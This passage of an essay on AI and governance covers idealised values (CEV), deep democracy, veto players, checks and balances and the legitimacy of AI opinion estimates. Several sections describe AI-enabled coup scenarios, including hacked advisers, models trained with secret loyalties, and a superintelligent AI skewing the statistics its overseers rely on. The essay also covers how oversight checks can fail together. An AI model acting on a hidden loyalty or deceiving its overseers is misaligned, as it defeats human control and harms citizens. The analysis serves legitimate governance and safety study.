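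Norlin replied that these arguments apply only to advisers who know everything. An adviser who knows only as much as the actual woman could take in can remain recognisably the same person. That version is more defensible, but it loses much of what made CEV distinctive. A resident who has learned all she can about a bus lane and thought it over calmly resembles a member of a good citizens' assembly, and the town can invite her to join one.

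### Why idealise, and by which procedure?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked why anyone who thinks that a person's wants determine what is good for her should look beyond the wants she actually has. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains the challenge with Enoch's example of a watch:

1. People charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time, which the watch could get wrong.
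2. According to the theory, informed wants don't track an independent truth about what is good for a person. They make it true.
3. If the reading on a watch made it that time, a low battery would be no reason to distrust the watch.
4. So the theory needs some other reason to prefer informed wants to actual ones, and Enoch argues that the usual reasons assume an independent standard after all.

Sobel answers that information ensures that a want is directed at the real option and not at a false picture of it. In a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, the organisers might cleanse her palate between flavours and vary their order, so that she reacts to the ice cream and not to another taste, such as toothpaste. They can do this without assuming that there is a correct favourite independent of her tastes.

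This is a convincing reason to give people accurate information, but CEV also makes them wiser and more like their ideals. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that these further steps may have no single correct form:

1. Many procedures could count as idealising a person, and they may lead to different values. She might meet the same arguments in a different order, or read a novel that turns altruists into egoists.
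2. The facts about the world don't determine which procedure is best.
3. Her present attitudes may not determine it either, because she can be as divided about how to reflect as she is about what to do.
4. Letting her idealised self choose the procedure is circular, and nearly any procedure, including brainwashing, could produce someone who approves of it.
5. So there may be no single answer to the question of what she would want after ideal reflection.

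To illustrate the problem, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" would rather have intricate machines that scatter patterns of light than a world of happy puppies, and can't explain why to the original Joe. The original has no obvious way to tell whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or has become alien.

One reply is that different procedures might converge on the same values, though nobody has evidence that they would. A stronger reply is that people can act on partial agreement. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealised selves would want to spend their resources eating bricks, so he can treat doing so as a mistake even if they disagree about much else. A reader of his essay suggested idealising in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next, but conceded that even simple steps involve value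 judgements. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves can be excellent advisers but have no authority unless the actual person grants it.

A government could try to avoid these disputes by treating CEV as evidence of what is good for people instead of as what makes it good. It could then tolerate some errors, as it does with any instrument, but it would have no second source for humanity's volition to check the results against.

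### Whom to include and how to weight them

Even a perfect method of extrapolating volitions would need a list of the people to include. Arbital recommends everyone now alive, including infants and people who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals, the dead and intelligent beings on other planets. If people would care about animals after reflection, their extrapolated volitions could protect animals or add them to the list. Including everyone now alive is a simple enough rule for people to agree on without fighting over it.

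The weaker part of the case for excluding the dead and animals is that they can't withdraw their political support. Infants can't either, yet Arbital includes them, mainly because it would be unkind not to. A reader of the article listed several alternatives: equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, equal weight for every human who has ever lived, equal weight for future people, or weight in proportion to people's current influence. None is obviously neutral. The reader noted that giving each living person an equal share would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the plan needs.

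Yudkowsky's best reply was that a collective procedure could later correct the programmers' choices, for example by extending citizenship to chimpanzees. He rejected starting with a separate wish for each person because that would permanently fix the programmers' rules for how the wishes interact. He argued that a collective procedure could later choose individual rights, though it could also choose to abolish them. He accepted that 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, and offered the Last Judge as protection.

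The Arbital article adds a second check. After extrapolating everyone's volition, the AI would extrapolate the volition of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution. The contributors' extrapolated volition could accept or reject the first result but not amend it. If it rejected the result, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would ignore everybody else if they had unchecked power. If it rejected that version too, the AI would shut down safely, and people would rethink what to do or follow a fallback plan agreed beforehand. Yudkowsky designed this check for a world of "selfish bastards" who would happily own artificial minds as slaves. It would give the AI's builders a power that no other citizens had.

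The rule for combining wishes can fail as badly as the list of people. Suppose that extrapolated people bargain, and that if they fail to agree, a random person becomes dictator. Ninety-nine per cent of them would create a future worth 1 to each person in the majority, while 1 per cent would create a hell worth −100. For the majority, the expected value of no agreement is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

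They would do better to give the 1 per cent all the world's resources in return for a promise not to hurt anyone, since that outcome is worth 0 to them. Yudkowsky credited this objection to Thomas Cederborg in 2023 and agreed that it ruled out starting negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who might overlook such a flaw, possibly including himself, could not be trusted to implement CEV.

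### Deep democracy

Tyler John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, proposes a different way to take everyone into account. His proposal is for people who can't build AI that shares their own values, or who think it would be wrong or dangerous to try. He would align AGI with a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function", which is the ideal he thinks quadratic voting and bargaining theory aim for. The outcome would depend on how many people cared about something and how much, so 51 per cent of people could not simply impose their wishes, and even a very unusual value would keep some place in the future.

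John also sees this as a hedge against moral error. If some uses of resources are vastly more valuable than others, a society that gives every moral view a share of them will probably put some toward the most valuable uses. Suppose there are 100 equally popular views, only one is right, and the value it creates is proportional to the resources it receives. Equal shares guarantee 1 per cent of the possible value, while a lottery for total control gives a 1 per cent chance of all of it. The expected value is the same, but sharing, like insurance, removes the risk of getting nothing. It also means that nobody has to race or fight for control of AGI.

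One critic replied that the proposal is close to being good by definition, since few people would object to a process that responded deeply to everyone's values. Specifying the process is difficult, because any actual rule involves trade-offs of the kind Arrow's theorem describes. The critic also doubted that an AI company would ever choose one set of values for "the AGI", because companies sell many models for many purposes, and customers want systems that follow their instructions rather than a grand moral plan.

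The same critic argued that trade already does much of what John wants, because it lets people direct resources towards what they care about most. Suppose the gains given earlier for Ana, Ben and Chloe are in pounds per week, so that the full lane is worth £9, £8 and £1 to them and the rush-hour lane is worth £5 to each. If the town builds the full lane, and Ana pays Chloe £2.50 a week while Ben pays her £2, then they end up with £6.50, £6 and £5.50. All three do better than with the rush-hour lane, and nobody has to decide whether fairness means the largest total or the best deal for the person who gains least.

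The bargain fails if Ana has no money, even though the lane matters just as much to her. In a town of 100,000, everyone who gained from the lane would also be tempted to let others pay. The critic accepts that trade gives too little say to people without resources and suggests that a lot of redistribution might be part of the answer. This is reasonable, but some public procedure would have to decide how much to redistribute and to whom. Trade can settle many disputes that John would give to AGI, but only after people have decided who owns what.

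### Ruler, source of proposals or holder of a veto

A constitution could give a CEV-like procedure three different jobs. As a ruler, it would determine what people would want after reflection, and the state would do it. Suppose it ordered a town to ban private cars because residents would favour a ban after a century of thought. Protests from residents would not show that the order was wrong, because it rests on what they would want if they knew much more. If they approved of the ban ten years later, that might be because living without cars had changed them. Residents therefore could not tell from either reaction whether the AI's model of them was excellent or badly flawed.

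Explanations would help a little, but Yudkowsky thought that CEV should not argue with people or even display its reasoning. He feared that people would consult their extrapolated volitions instead of working out their own philosophies. He also insisted that CEV has no moral authority and that nobody is obliged to agree with it. These limits are sensible for emergency help from a superintelligent AI, which is how he described CEV's purpose, but they fit poorly with a ruler who issues laws and expects people to obey them.

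If the procedure only makes proposals, residents can decide whether a proposal is a good idea without knowing whether it matches their extrapolated volition. Using Yudkowsky's notion of distance, the town can test a short-distance proposal by explaining it and holding a vote, and a medium-distance one by giving a citizens' assembly time to study it. A long-distance proposal, which nobody can understand, would fail. The procedure would still influence the agenda, and people might defer to a machine that is said to predict what their better selves would want, so they would also need other sources of proposals.

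A veto fits Yudkowsky's preference for caution, since he wanted humanity's future selves to be able to shout "Wait! Stop!" more easily than they could give orders. It reverses the role of his Last Judge, a human with a veto over the machine. But vetoes can also do harm. Suppose a council passes 100 measures, of which people would later regret 10. A procedure that blocks 80 per cent of the regrettable measures and 10 per cent of the others would block 8 bad measures and 9 good ones. Nobody could measure those error rates, because nobody finds out whether people would have regretted a vetoed measure.

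The damage from a mistaken veto depends on whether people can override it. If residents can pass the measure again after a year, the veto only delays it, and they can use that year to investigate the warning. If the veto is final, the lack of a right answer is almost as serious a problem as it would be if the machine ruled. A machine that could block every repeal would govern by keeping existing laws in force, and a mistaken veto in 1800 could have preserved slavery.

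## Institutional checks when AI does the work of the state

Most constitutions already give vetoes to people. A president can refuse to sign a bill, an upper house can reject it, and a court can strike it down. These powers rest on assumptions about how people in government behave, many of which would not hold for an AI administration.

### Madison's design

The classic defence of dividing power is James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 that urged New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Madison regarded elections as the main control on a government, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He argued that the legislature, the executive and the courts needed more than written limits on their power. Each needed the means to resist the others, and its members needed a personal motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract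 ambition," he wrote. A senator loses some of her own importance if she lets the president take over the Senate's powers, so she has a selfish reason to defend them.

Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. He made an exception for judges, who need special qualifications and whose permanent tenure soon frees them from depending on whoever appointed them. He also thought that if the legislature controlled the judges' salaries, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". Because the legislature was the strongest branch of a republic, he wanted to split it into two houses with different methods of election.

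The executive would probably be the strongest branch of a post-AI state. It already employs far more people than the legislature, and *Rapid fire governance*, an online chapter of Jordan Fisher's book *Liberty by Design*, argues that AI will multiply that advantage. The personal motives Madison relied on to make officials defend their branch might also disappear. An AI system has no salary or career to protect, so it would defend its branch's powers only if its designers had trained it to, and the same designers might have trained the systems in all three branches. The offices would still have to be held by people who would lose something if their branch lost its powers.

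Madison also considered protecting minorities by "creating a will in the community independent of the majority", such as a hereditary ruler. He thought this a precarious safeguard, because such a ruler might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone. The same objection applies to an AI guardian that nobody can remove.

### Veto players

In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis proposed comparing systems of checks by their veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement is needed to change a policy. Change is harder when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when the members of each body agree more among themselves.

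Suppose the town's bus lane operates for 4 hours a day, and the council and a residents' panel must both agree to any change. The council wants 10 hours and the panel wants 5. Each accepts any change that brings the hours closer to the number it wants. The council would accept anything between 4 and 16 hours and the panel anything between 4 and 6, so they can agree only on a number between 4 and 6. If a third body with a veto wanted 7 hours, it would accept anything between 4 and 10, so its veto would make no difference. If it wanted 3 hours, no change would be possible.

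The number of vetoes can therefore be misleading. Three AI reviewers with the same training would probably have much the same goals, in which case they would restrain the government little more than one would.

Extra vetoes can also give administrators more freedom. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that judges and bureaucrats become more independent when policy is hard to change. Suppose the law specifies only that the lane operates "at busy times", and the AI administration decides what that means. If it picks any figure between 5 and 10 hours, the council would object to fewer hours and the panel to more, so they can't agree on a correction. The further apart the council's and panel's preferences are, the more the administration can decide. According to a review from the Independent Institute, Tsebelis similarly predicted that greater policy stability in the European Union would shift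 power to appointed officials and the courts.

### The cost of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how large a majority a group should require to make a decision. A higher threshold makes it less likely that others will impose a harmful decision on a member, but agreement then takes more time and resources to reach. They recommended the threshold that minimizes the sum of these two burdens, which may vary with the kind of decision.

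Let q be the share of members who must agree. Suppose the expected harm from being outvoted is 100(1 − q) and the burden of reaching agreement is 80q⁴.

| Share who must agree | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if agreement costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50 | 5 | 55 | 53 |
| Two thirds | 33 | 16 | 49 | 41 |
| Four fifths | 20 | 33 | 53 | 36 |
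| Everyone | 0 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

Of these four thresholds, two thirds is the least burdensome. If AI mediators such as the Habermas Machine halved the burden of reaching agreement, four fifths would be less burdensome than two thirds. Better mediation is thus a reason to require larger majorities, at least where a bad decision would be worse than no decision.

But the calculation leaves out the harm a minority can do by blocking a change. In a state run by AI, the system keeps following its old instructions until people agree on new ones. Under a four-fifths rule, 21 per cent of a parliament could keep a faulty benefits system running. A constitution could instead require two thirds to give the AI administration a new power and only one third to suspend an existing one. Stopping housing benefit altogether could do more harm than the fault, so the constitution would also need a fallback, such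 as paying every tenant last month's amount during an investigation.

### Checks that nobody wrote down

Even an order that gets past every formal veto needs someone to carry it out. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and then his deputy resigned instead. A third official obeyed, but the resignations had alerted Congress and the public. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites this episode, along with corporate whistleblowers and soldiers who refuse to join coups, as evidence that reluctant subordinates limit their leaders' power.

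*Liberty by Design* lists more than two dozen such informal checks. Staff can quit, strike or leak. Police officers can decide not to enforce a law when enforcing it would be unjust. Tyrants often have to choose between loyal followers and competent ones, and eventually they die. Large conspiracies are hard to keep secret. If a plot needs 50 people and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only three people, that chance rises to 86 per cent.

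Automation removes these checks. A system that obeys its owner doesn't refuse orders, and employees can't leak what they don't see. A strike has little force when machines can do the strikers' work. An oversight committee can lose power even if its legal position stays the same, because it has always relied on staff to go around their bosses and tell it about wrongdoing. Elections may also come too late. Fisher calculates that if AI makes a government work ten times as fast, a four-year term will be equivalent to forty years in office.

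Davidson and colleagues describe how a leader might exploit this. In one scenario, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. In another, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that it tells all the officers at once that a coup already has broad support. The plotters may not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. An AI system might also have a secret loyalty, meaning its makers trained it to serve one person while appearing to serve the institution.

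These scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts and, in some cases, robots that can replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how likely the scenarios are. The informal checks have often failed, since soldiers have joined coups and officials have carried out atrocities. A clerk who can quietly ignore an illegal order can also ignore a lawful one from a government she dislikes. Well-designed machines could conceivably be better than people at refusing to take part in such abuses and at carrying out lawful orders.

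### Checks that fail together

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that seemingly independent checks may fail together when an AI is far more capable than its overseers. He starts with central banks, which know more about monetary policy than the politicians who oversee them. Even if a bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor and later replace her. These other checks still work because legislators and their own economists can see whether inflation is on target.

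Suppose a superintelligent AI allocates a country's health spending. Publishing its reasoning helps only if someone can follow it, and a committee hearing helps only if the members can tell a good answer from a bad one. The power to switch the AI off helps only if people know when to use it. All three checks depend on people's ability to judge the AI's work, and the AI might be able to influence the statistics they use to judge it.

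Rost's argument is conceptual, and it is strongest for a single AI whose reasoning no human could follow even with full access. It is weaker where results are easy to check. For example, a tenant who could not design a benefits system can still tell that her rent money hasn't arrived. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge the outcomes, and having several AI systems check one another.

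Some simple arithmetic shows how much shared failures matter. Suppose a court, a legislative inspector and an outside auditor each miss 10 per cent of abuses. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same abuse only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent of the time. But suppose that 30 per cent of the time they share one fate, perhaps because they all use the same AI model to read the evidence. They then miss

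0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0307

or about 3.1 per cent of abuses. Out of 1,000 abuses, 31 get past all three instead of one. A fourth check with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared failures alone account for 30 of the 31. Reducing the shared cases from 30 to 10 per cent would cut the misses to 1.1 per cent. The problem resembles that of voters who share an adviser.

Checks also stop good proposals. If each of the three independently blocks 10 per cent of them, only 0.9³, or 73 per cent, get through. If a state instead required two objections to stop a proposal, 97 per cent of good proposals would pass, but the share of abuses missed would rise from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent with independent checks, and from 3.1 to 5.0 per cent with the shared failures above. Giving every body a veto therefore prevents fewer additional abuses when the bodies tend to make the same mistakes.

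### AI that refuses illegal orders

One way to replace the check that reluctant officials provide is to design government AI agents that also refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Law-Following AI*, and add that the agents should refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful orders. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal but not law-following, and that obeys the law mainly to keep its boss out of trouble.

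O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who will suffer permanent damage to his eyesight unless he takes medicine every day for a month. A warden who wants to punish him forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. Under American law, the prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his rights. If an AI warden does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal "person", the state may be immune, and the medical staff were deceived. Congress could create a right to sue the government in such cases. But money wouldn't restore his sight, so O'Keefe and colleagues also want the state to test AI agents before giving them such jobs, and to reject any that score too low.

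Such a test would have to measure both whether an agent knows the law and whether it obeys it. Models have improved quickly at legal reasoning. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 earned no higher than a B in 2022. But an agent with a secret loyalty might pass every test and break the law later. Davidson and colleagues therefore want auditors to inspect the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it.

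Someone also has to decide what the law means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that applying written rules to new situations has always been difficult and controversial. An AI agent might follow the literal text or the legislature's purpose, and its designers' choice between them could settle thousands of cases. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), AI can already draft legislation and write opinions like a judge's. If one model drafted the law, interpreted it and carried it out, its obedience to the law would offer little protection. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about which orders are legal. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion that military AI could stay out of such crises and leave them to human soldiers.

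Perfect obedience to the law can also be harsh. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that legislators wrote most laws for people and expected only partial enforcement. A clerk may accept a housing-benefit form that arrives a day late, but a strict machine would reject every late form. Participants at the workshop also worried that talk of an AI's legal duties could draw attention away from the company that built it. The approach also depends on good laws, since an agent that follows every law will follow those of a parliament that has abolished elections.

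### Separate models and the power of the purse

If the legislature, the executive and the courts all ran on one company's model, a single flaw or secret loyalty could affect all three. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several suppliers, and warn that separate organisations still share a single point of failure if they all rely on systems from one AI project. Fisher proposes that several independently developed AI systems audit one another. He wants the first audits done while humans still build the systems, because people couldn't rely on an untrusted AI to audit its successor.

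*AgentCity* (2026) applies the separation of powers to a community of AI agents. The agents write the rules, software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. The judges see the audit trail and the voting record, but can't make or carry out rules. They also set limits that the agents can't change, such as the minimum number of votes and the conditions for freezing the system. Separating these jobs doesn't guarantee that the agents think differently.

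Using different suppliers doesn't guarantee that AI systems will make independent errors. The nine models in Kohli's experiment came from seven families but were equivalent to only about two independent voters. The state could measure the problem by planting 1,000 fake abuses in test records and counting how many each branch's system missed and how many all three missed. If each missed 100 but all three missed the same 31, legislators would know that they had far less protection than they might expect from three separate contracts.

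Fisher also wants the legislature to have as much computing power as the executive. In the United States, inspectors general already look for wrongdoing inside federal agencies, but they work within the executive they inspect. Fisher proposes AI inspectors that both branches have vetted, with access to everything the executive's AI systems receive and produce. If these inspectors found unconstitutional conduct, Congress could quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing.

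Madison's point about salaries also applies to computing budgets. If the executive could cut the legislature's or the courts' computing budget, their independence would be merely nominal. The power to suspend payments would work better against rented computers than against government-owned data centres, where someone would have to be able and willing to turn the machines off. The legislature would also need to be able to suspend one function at a time. If it could only shut down everything, it would rarely dare to, because benefits and ambulance dispatch would stop too.

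### Logs, courts and rights

Many governments already keep records of how they use AI. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) mentions impact assessments, public registers and logging requirements. It also warns that fixed, repeatable checks can help a later government, because its officials can study them from the inside and test their limits. For example, if the system raises an alarm whenever an official searches the records of 50 political opponents, the next minister can avoid the alarm by searching 49 at a time.

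Unannounced random inspections are harder to get around, but they find repeated abuses more easily than single ones. Suppose inspectors examine a random 1 per cent of decisions and recognise every abuse they see. They have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 300 unlawful benefit cuts, but only a 1 per cent chance of finding a single unlawful arrest, so arrests and orders to use force would need individual review. Publishing the full log would expose private information about tenants. The state could instead let courts and inspectors read the records, and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them.

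To test a decision made by AI, a court needs access to the files, the power to demand the model, and its own experts and computers to run it. It could then repeat a tenant's benefit decision with only her ethnicity changed and see whether the result changed. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although its maker kept its workings a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limitations. According to Rost, later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers.

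Courts also need rules that the administration can't override by calculation. A constitution could guarantee regular elections, free speech and a hearing before a human judge, and forbid the state to take away someone's liberty because an estimated 80 per cent of the public would approve. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that the governed must authorise algorithmic power, and that individuals keep a right to resist systems that impose an orthodoxy or intrude on conscience. In practice, someone who depends on a benefit can resist only if there is another way to claim it, such as a paper form and a human official. The list of protected rights should probably be short, since its drafters will make mistakes too, and the strongest candidates are the rights people need to challenge everything else.

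### Who checks the opinion estimates

If a government acts on opinion estimates, the office that produces them has great power even if it never falsifies an answer. It can leave awkward questions off the survey, draw its sample from a list that leaves out recent arrivals, or choose a model in which people who don't answer think like those who do. It can also decide what to publish.

Selective publication alone can reverse a result. Suppose 49 per cent of residents support the lane. An honest poll of 1,000 people will show a majority in favour about a quarter of the time. If the office runs five such polls and publishes only the most favourable, it has about a 77 per cent chance of announcing a majority without falsifying any figure.

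The best protection is probably to split these powers among different bodies and keep the executive out of all of them. The governing party, the opposition and citizens with enough signatures could each put questions on the survey. A statistics office could draw the sample, and two teams using models from different suppliers could each produce an estimate. A public register would list every survey before it began, with a fixed publication date. Outside researchers would get the anonymised answers, and anyone could run a rival poll. Courts could overturn decisions that relied on an unregistered survey.

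An estimating office's budget would need protection for several years at a time, for the reason Madison gave about salaries. Its staff would need protection too. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about leaders who replace the staff of electoral commissions with loyal AI, because those commissions exist to restrain leaders. Leaders would be just as tempted to replace the staff of an estimating office.

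Two teams that use the same sample will still share its errors. The state could therefore hold an ordinary vote on a few randomly chosen questions and compare the results with the estimates. The office that produces the estimates would have no control over the count. The figures wouldn't match exactly, because the people who vote differ from those who don't.

### Concentrating AI or spreading it

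All these checks assume that the state controls the most powerful AI systems. The alternative is to give many people powerful AI of their own. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) distinguishes this from putting superintelligent AI under a democratic government, which he fears would force everyone to do what the majority wants.

Dickens's plan would begin by giving everyone a capable AI assistant that is not superintelligent. Developers would then give everyone an improved version, but not one powerful enough to defeat all the existing assistants combined, and would repeat this indefinitely. A developer that kept a new version for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it couldn't win. Whoever builds the strongest AI may not want to share it, and Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of getting around that problem.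 The plan would also require an international agreement to keep progress slow, with monitoring of chips and a way to shut down data centres. He would rather pause AI development altogether.

Concentrating control of AI makes a single seizure of power catastrophic, but spreading it gives more people the means to cause a catastrophe. If a government with sole control of advanced AI had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, the chance over fifty years would be about 40 per cent. If instead ten million people had such systems, one in a million of them attempted a catastrophic attack during those fifty years, and each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would also be about 40 per cent. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, which would depend heavily on whether attack turns out to be easier than defence.

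Dickens adds that AI systems with different goals might threaten or fight one another, and that spreading AI among people wouldn't help those who can't own it, such as farm animals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither arrangement is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can hold the powerful to account and contest their decisions.

A state could spread some AI capabilities widely and restrict others. Fisher wants every citizen to have a guaranteed share of computing power that she can't sell, and open AI models that can reason well but can't design weapons of mass destruction. Davidson and colleagues would share general-purpose AI widely, closely monitor the use of powerful hacking tools, and divide command of military AI so that no one person controls enough to stage a coup. A citizen could then use her own model to check a benefit decision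 or read a minister's accounts. The model wouldn't protect her from a robot army, so she would still depend on the people who share command of that army refusing to act together against her.

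## Legitimacy and the consent of those who lose

Suppose every institutional check works. The courts are independent and nobody has tampered with the opinion estimates. A town's AI administration replaces some parking spaces with a bus lane because estimated support is 55 per cent. A shopkeeper whose customers used those spaces may still ask why she should accept the decision. Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a decision that went against them "losers' consent".

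Surveys and experiments can show whether people on the losing side of a town's decision are likely to accept it, but not whether they have good reason to. They might accept it because the town deceived them, or reject it even though the town treated them fairly.

### Could a perfect estimate replace an election?

Imagine an opinion estimate with no error, which always gives the percentages that a vote with full turnout would have given. It could also name the winner of an election, as Multivac does in "Franchise". The case for letting it replace voting is simple:

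1. A vote has authority because it shows which option more people want.
2. A perfect estimate shows the same thing.
3. So a perfect estimate has the same authority, and it is cheaper.

The main theories of legitimacy divide over the first step.

Defenders of the instrumental view hold that a procedure has authority if it produces better results than the alternatives. Since a perfect estimate would pick the same options as a vote, they have no objection in principle to replacing the vote with the estimate, though they would ask about side effects, such as whether ministers would stay honest without elections to fear. But if an AI system could choose better policies than those the majority wants, the same reasoning would support ignoring both the vote and the estimate. The shopkeeper's reason to accept the bus lane would then be that the town is better off with it, which she disputes.

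People disagree about what justice requires, and each person tends to understand her own interests better than other people's. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that in these conditions a state can treat people as equals, in a way they can all see, only by giving each an equal say. With an equal say, a person who loses a vote has had as much power over the result as anyone who won.

A survey of 1,000 people in a town of 100,000 fails this test because it gives the other 99,000 no influence. A perfect estimate is harder to dismiss, since it would change if the shopkeeper changed her mind. But she would not have done anything. The administration would have measured her opinion and acted on it, and she could not see for herself that it had counted her equally. On Christiano's view, the first step is therefore false, because a vote has authority as an exercise of equal power and not only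 as a source of information. His view can survive the objection that this power is worth very little because a single vote almost never changes a result, since it requires that people have equal power, however little each person has.

The philosopher David Estlund sets two conditions for legitimacy. People with any reasonable point of view must be able to accept the procedure, and it must tend to make correct decisions more often than a random choice would. Tossing a coin is fair but fails the second condition. Rule by experts may meet the second but fails the first, because knowing best doesn't entitle anyone to give orders, and people can reasonably disagree about who knows best.

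A perfect estimate would be correct as often as a vote, so Estlund's theory would let it replace the vote only if no one could reasonably object to it. Somebody has to run the model and vouch for it, and a resident could distrust that person for the same reasons she distrusts rule by experts. Her objection would be weaker if the town regularly held real votes on randomly chosen questions and the results always matched the estimates. Estlund's theory is thus more open than Christiano's to replacing votes with estimates, but only if ordinary people can check the estimates.

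In a parallel case from medicine, researchers have proposed software that predicts which treatment a patient would want when she can no longer say. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that even a highly accurate prediction differs from an advance directive, in which the patient writes down her choices beforehand, because the directive authorises others to act for her and a prediction is only evidence of what she would probably prefer. This is a good reason to want directives, but many patients never write one, and a prediction may then be the best guide available. A town has less reason to rely on predictions, because it can ask its residents.

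### Deferring to a mini-public

Cristina Lafont's objection to mini-publics arises because members change their minds, which is what supporters value most. The members resemble the public on the first day, but by the last they have heard evidence and arguments that the public hasn't, so their opinions may no longer match everyone else's. If the government simply enacts their recommendations, other citizens have to obey conclusions that they didn't reach and can't correct, which Lafont calls blind deference.

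An outsider who disagrees with an assembly's decision might still have disagreed if she had taken part, though a supporter might tell her otherwise. Suppose that 60 of an assembly's 100 members begin by opposing the bus lane. After three weekends, 25 of the 60 have changed sides and nobody has moved the other way, so the assembly backs the lane by 65 to 35. A resident who opposes the lane learns that 35 of the 60 members who started out agreeing with her still do, so her best guess is that she would have kept her view too. She still has a reason to look at the evidence, because everyone who changed sides came to support the lane.

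People who favour selection by lot reply that citizens already defer to parliaments whose debates they haven't followed. They add that members of a mini-public at least resemble their neighbours and have no donors or re-election to consider. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, these advocates also argue that a large and diverse enough random group can represent the public while drawing on its range of opinions and knowledge. Lafont can answer that voters keep some control over a parliament because they can remove it, but lack this control over a mini-public, which disbands after its last meeting.

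Supporters can add that a lottery gives everybody the same chance of a seat, though in a large country that chance is tiny. If a state with 50 million adults held ten assemblies of 150 people every year, about one adult in 550 would serve over sixty years. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, note that only 8 to 13 per cent of those invited typically accept.

A better reply is to let everyone else make the final decision. Ireland held a referendum on abortion in 2018 after a citizens' assembly had studied the question, so voters could follow the assembly's advice or, if they didn't trust it, reject it. Lafont accepts mini-publics that inform or challenge public opinion in this way, but objects to giving them the final decision.

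Her objection is even stronger against a simulated mini-public. Revel and Pénigaud point out that members of a real assembly form bonds and take responsibility, jointly and individually, for what they propose. The shopkeeper can invite one of them to a public meeting and ask what changed his mind. If an AI system has predicted the assembly's verdict instead, she can ask for a transcript, but it won't show a real person changing his mind.

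### Evidence for a decision, or the decision itself

In a 2025 article, Lim and Savulescu distinguish between using AI predictions of people's policy preferences as evidence and using them as the decision procedure. The town council might use a prediction as evidence that night-shift hospital staff would object to losing their parking. It could then ask some of them, change the plan, vote on it and defend its vote. If predictions were the decision procedure, the law might require the town to build the lane whenever predicted support passed 50 per cent. A false prediction would then produce the wrong result unless someone had the power to intervene.

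Lim and Savulescu support the first use. They suggest that policymakers could screen proposals for likely objections, check their beliefs about what the public will accept, and use predictions to help justify a policy. They also distinguish predictions about a group from predictions about an individual, and a person's preferences from the values behind them. A model might correctly predict that the shopkeeper opposes the lane but wrongly infer that she doesn't care about bus passengers. A council that relied on this inference might never offer her a compromise she would accept, such as a few loading bays.

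*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, an earlier article that Savulescu co-wrote, limits the weight of public preferences in another way. It gives an important role to preferences formed with as little bias and prejudice as possible when reasonable philosophers disagree, but holds that even a very widespread preference should not prevail when different ethical theories firmly agree. This would protect a minority from a hateful majority, but someone has to declare that the philosophers agree, and the shopkeeper may have as little reason to defer to philosophers as to a model.

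An estimate meant as evidence can also become the decision procedure in practice. If a council follows the estimate on 99 measures out of 100 and has to explain itself only when it doesn't, the estimate determines most decisions, whatever its legal status. The council could guard against this by making its members publish their own reasons before they see the estimate. Voters could then tell whether members had used the estimate to inform their judgement or as a substitute for it.

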